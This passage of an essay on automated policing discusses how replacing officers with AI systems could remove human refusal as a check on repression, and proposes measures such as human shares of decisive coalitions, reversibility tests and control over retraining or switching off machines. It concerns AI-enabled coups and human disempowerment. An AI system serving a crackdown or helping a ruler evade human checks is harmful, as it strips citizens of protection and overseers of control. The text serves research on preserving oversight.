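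If machines only assist the police, a very large crowd can still force human officers to choose between shooting and refusing. Small and medium campaigns would probably fail more often, because the police would find their organisers, while the few that grow large would keep much of their earlier chance of success. Weak organisation within the movements could produce the same pattern. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing similar movements in places that bought the equipment at different times.

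In the figures, a mostly automated force would look much like a force of relatives or foreigners, since few people would dare to protest against either. The two should differ once an uprising breaks out. Personalised forces tend to split, but if machines have replaced the soldiers whom the ruler passed over, nobody is left to defect. Prosperity would also mean few protests and little defection, but surveys and emigration figures might show whether people were content or afraid to protest.

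Machines that refused unlawful orders would also produce almost no recorded defection, although protesters would be better off than with machines that always obeyed. Researchers coding the data would need a new rule for whether a machine can defect. Even then they might record few defections, because a ruler who knew the machines would refuse might never give the order. Forethought recommends that AI developers put rules against assisting coups into their terms of service for government contracts. If governments published those contracts, researchers could at least learn which machines were supposed to refuse. Where the law bans protest, the machines might refuse to shoot protesters but still arrest them, so deaths would fall much more than the success rate rose.

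Automated enforcement would make it harder for researchers to use the weather to separate these causes. Ritter and Conrad's method requires rain to affect repression only by keeping protesters at home. They argue that it does, because police have orders to turn out even in a downpour. But small drones often cannot fly in heavy rain, so rain might also reduce repression directly.

### Counting the people who can still refuse

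Researchers could avoid many of these problems by directly measuring how much a government depends on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking the role of AI in security forces as one indicator of lost human influence. It leaves open how to tell whether machines are helping people or displacing them, and at what point the loss becomes critical. In a later forum post, *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, one of the paper's co-authors names indicators as the project they most want to do but are not attempting, and asks for more ideas.

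The closest published proposal is RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It suggests requiring a minimum human presence in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose combined choices settle an outcome, in areas such as democratic government and the military. Governments would track the human share of these groups over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. They would also test whether they could return decisions to people if necessary.

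For protest, the simplest measure is the number of people needed for each arrest or patrol. The Chinese study of face recognition came close to measuring this with its results on police hiring. But a fall in that number would not show that officers had lost the power to refuse orders, since patrol cars and radios also let fewer officers do more work without ending that power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, another forum post, similarly criticizes figures on AI adoption because they do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away.

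A second measure is the share of the force under human command. It would show who is formally in charge, but it would also count an officer who approves every target without looking. The same post suggests testing overseers by sending them cases they should flag. A police inspector could add a dead man's name to an arrest list and see whether the officer noticed. One reader replied that such tests would mostly catch easily anticipated failures. They would miss an officer who sees the problem but stays silent for fear of liability. They would also measure attention more than willingness to refuse, since an officer who removes the dead man's name may still arrest every living organiser on the list.

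Researchers also cannot infer the loss of human control from the type of government or the quality of the machines. Sania and colleagues found that the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices recur in democracies and do not require especially accurate or advanced technology. One practice they examined is the use of "symbolic safeguards", and a rule requiring a person to approve each use of force could easily become such a safeguard.

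The number of people who must agree before a government can use force comes closest to what protesters need to know. A useful record would include the smallest number who could carry out a crackdown and the smallest number whose refusal could stop it. The second number should be reported alongside the total number of people in the force. In the ten-unit illustration, five human units can stop the ruler whether he has automated none of his force or half of it, but they are half of the human units if nothing is automated and all of them if half the force is. The record should also note how soon a refusal takes effect, because a pilot who refuses can stop an attack at once, while a mechanic's refusal may take weeks to stop one.

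The last measure is who can retrain the system, update it, change its list of permitted targets or switch it off. A promise that a machine will refuse unlawful orders gives little protection if one person can remove the refusal overnight. Giving more people access is not always safer, since each of them could join a plot or be targeted by hackers. It would be safer to require several people to approve a change and to let any one of them stop the machines.

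A city could apply RAND's test of reversibility by switching off its police machines for a day and seeing whether enough trained officers remained to do the work. If too few remained, its government could not quickly return to human enforcement.

Some relevant records already exist. The American aviation regulator issues permits for police drones, Chinese agencies have published procurement contracts, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts missions by ground robots. Researchers would still have to find out how many people each system needed and which of them could stop it.

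Democracies could require their police to publish that information. An autocrat would have little reason to do so and might exaggerate how much he had automated to frighten people. In autocracies, researchers would have to estimate staffing from contracts and police recruitment, as the Chinese study did.
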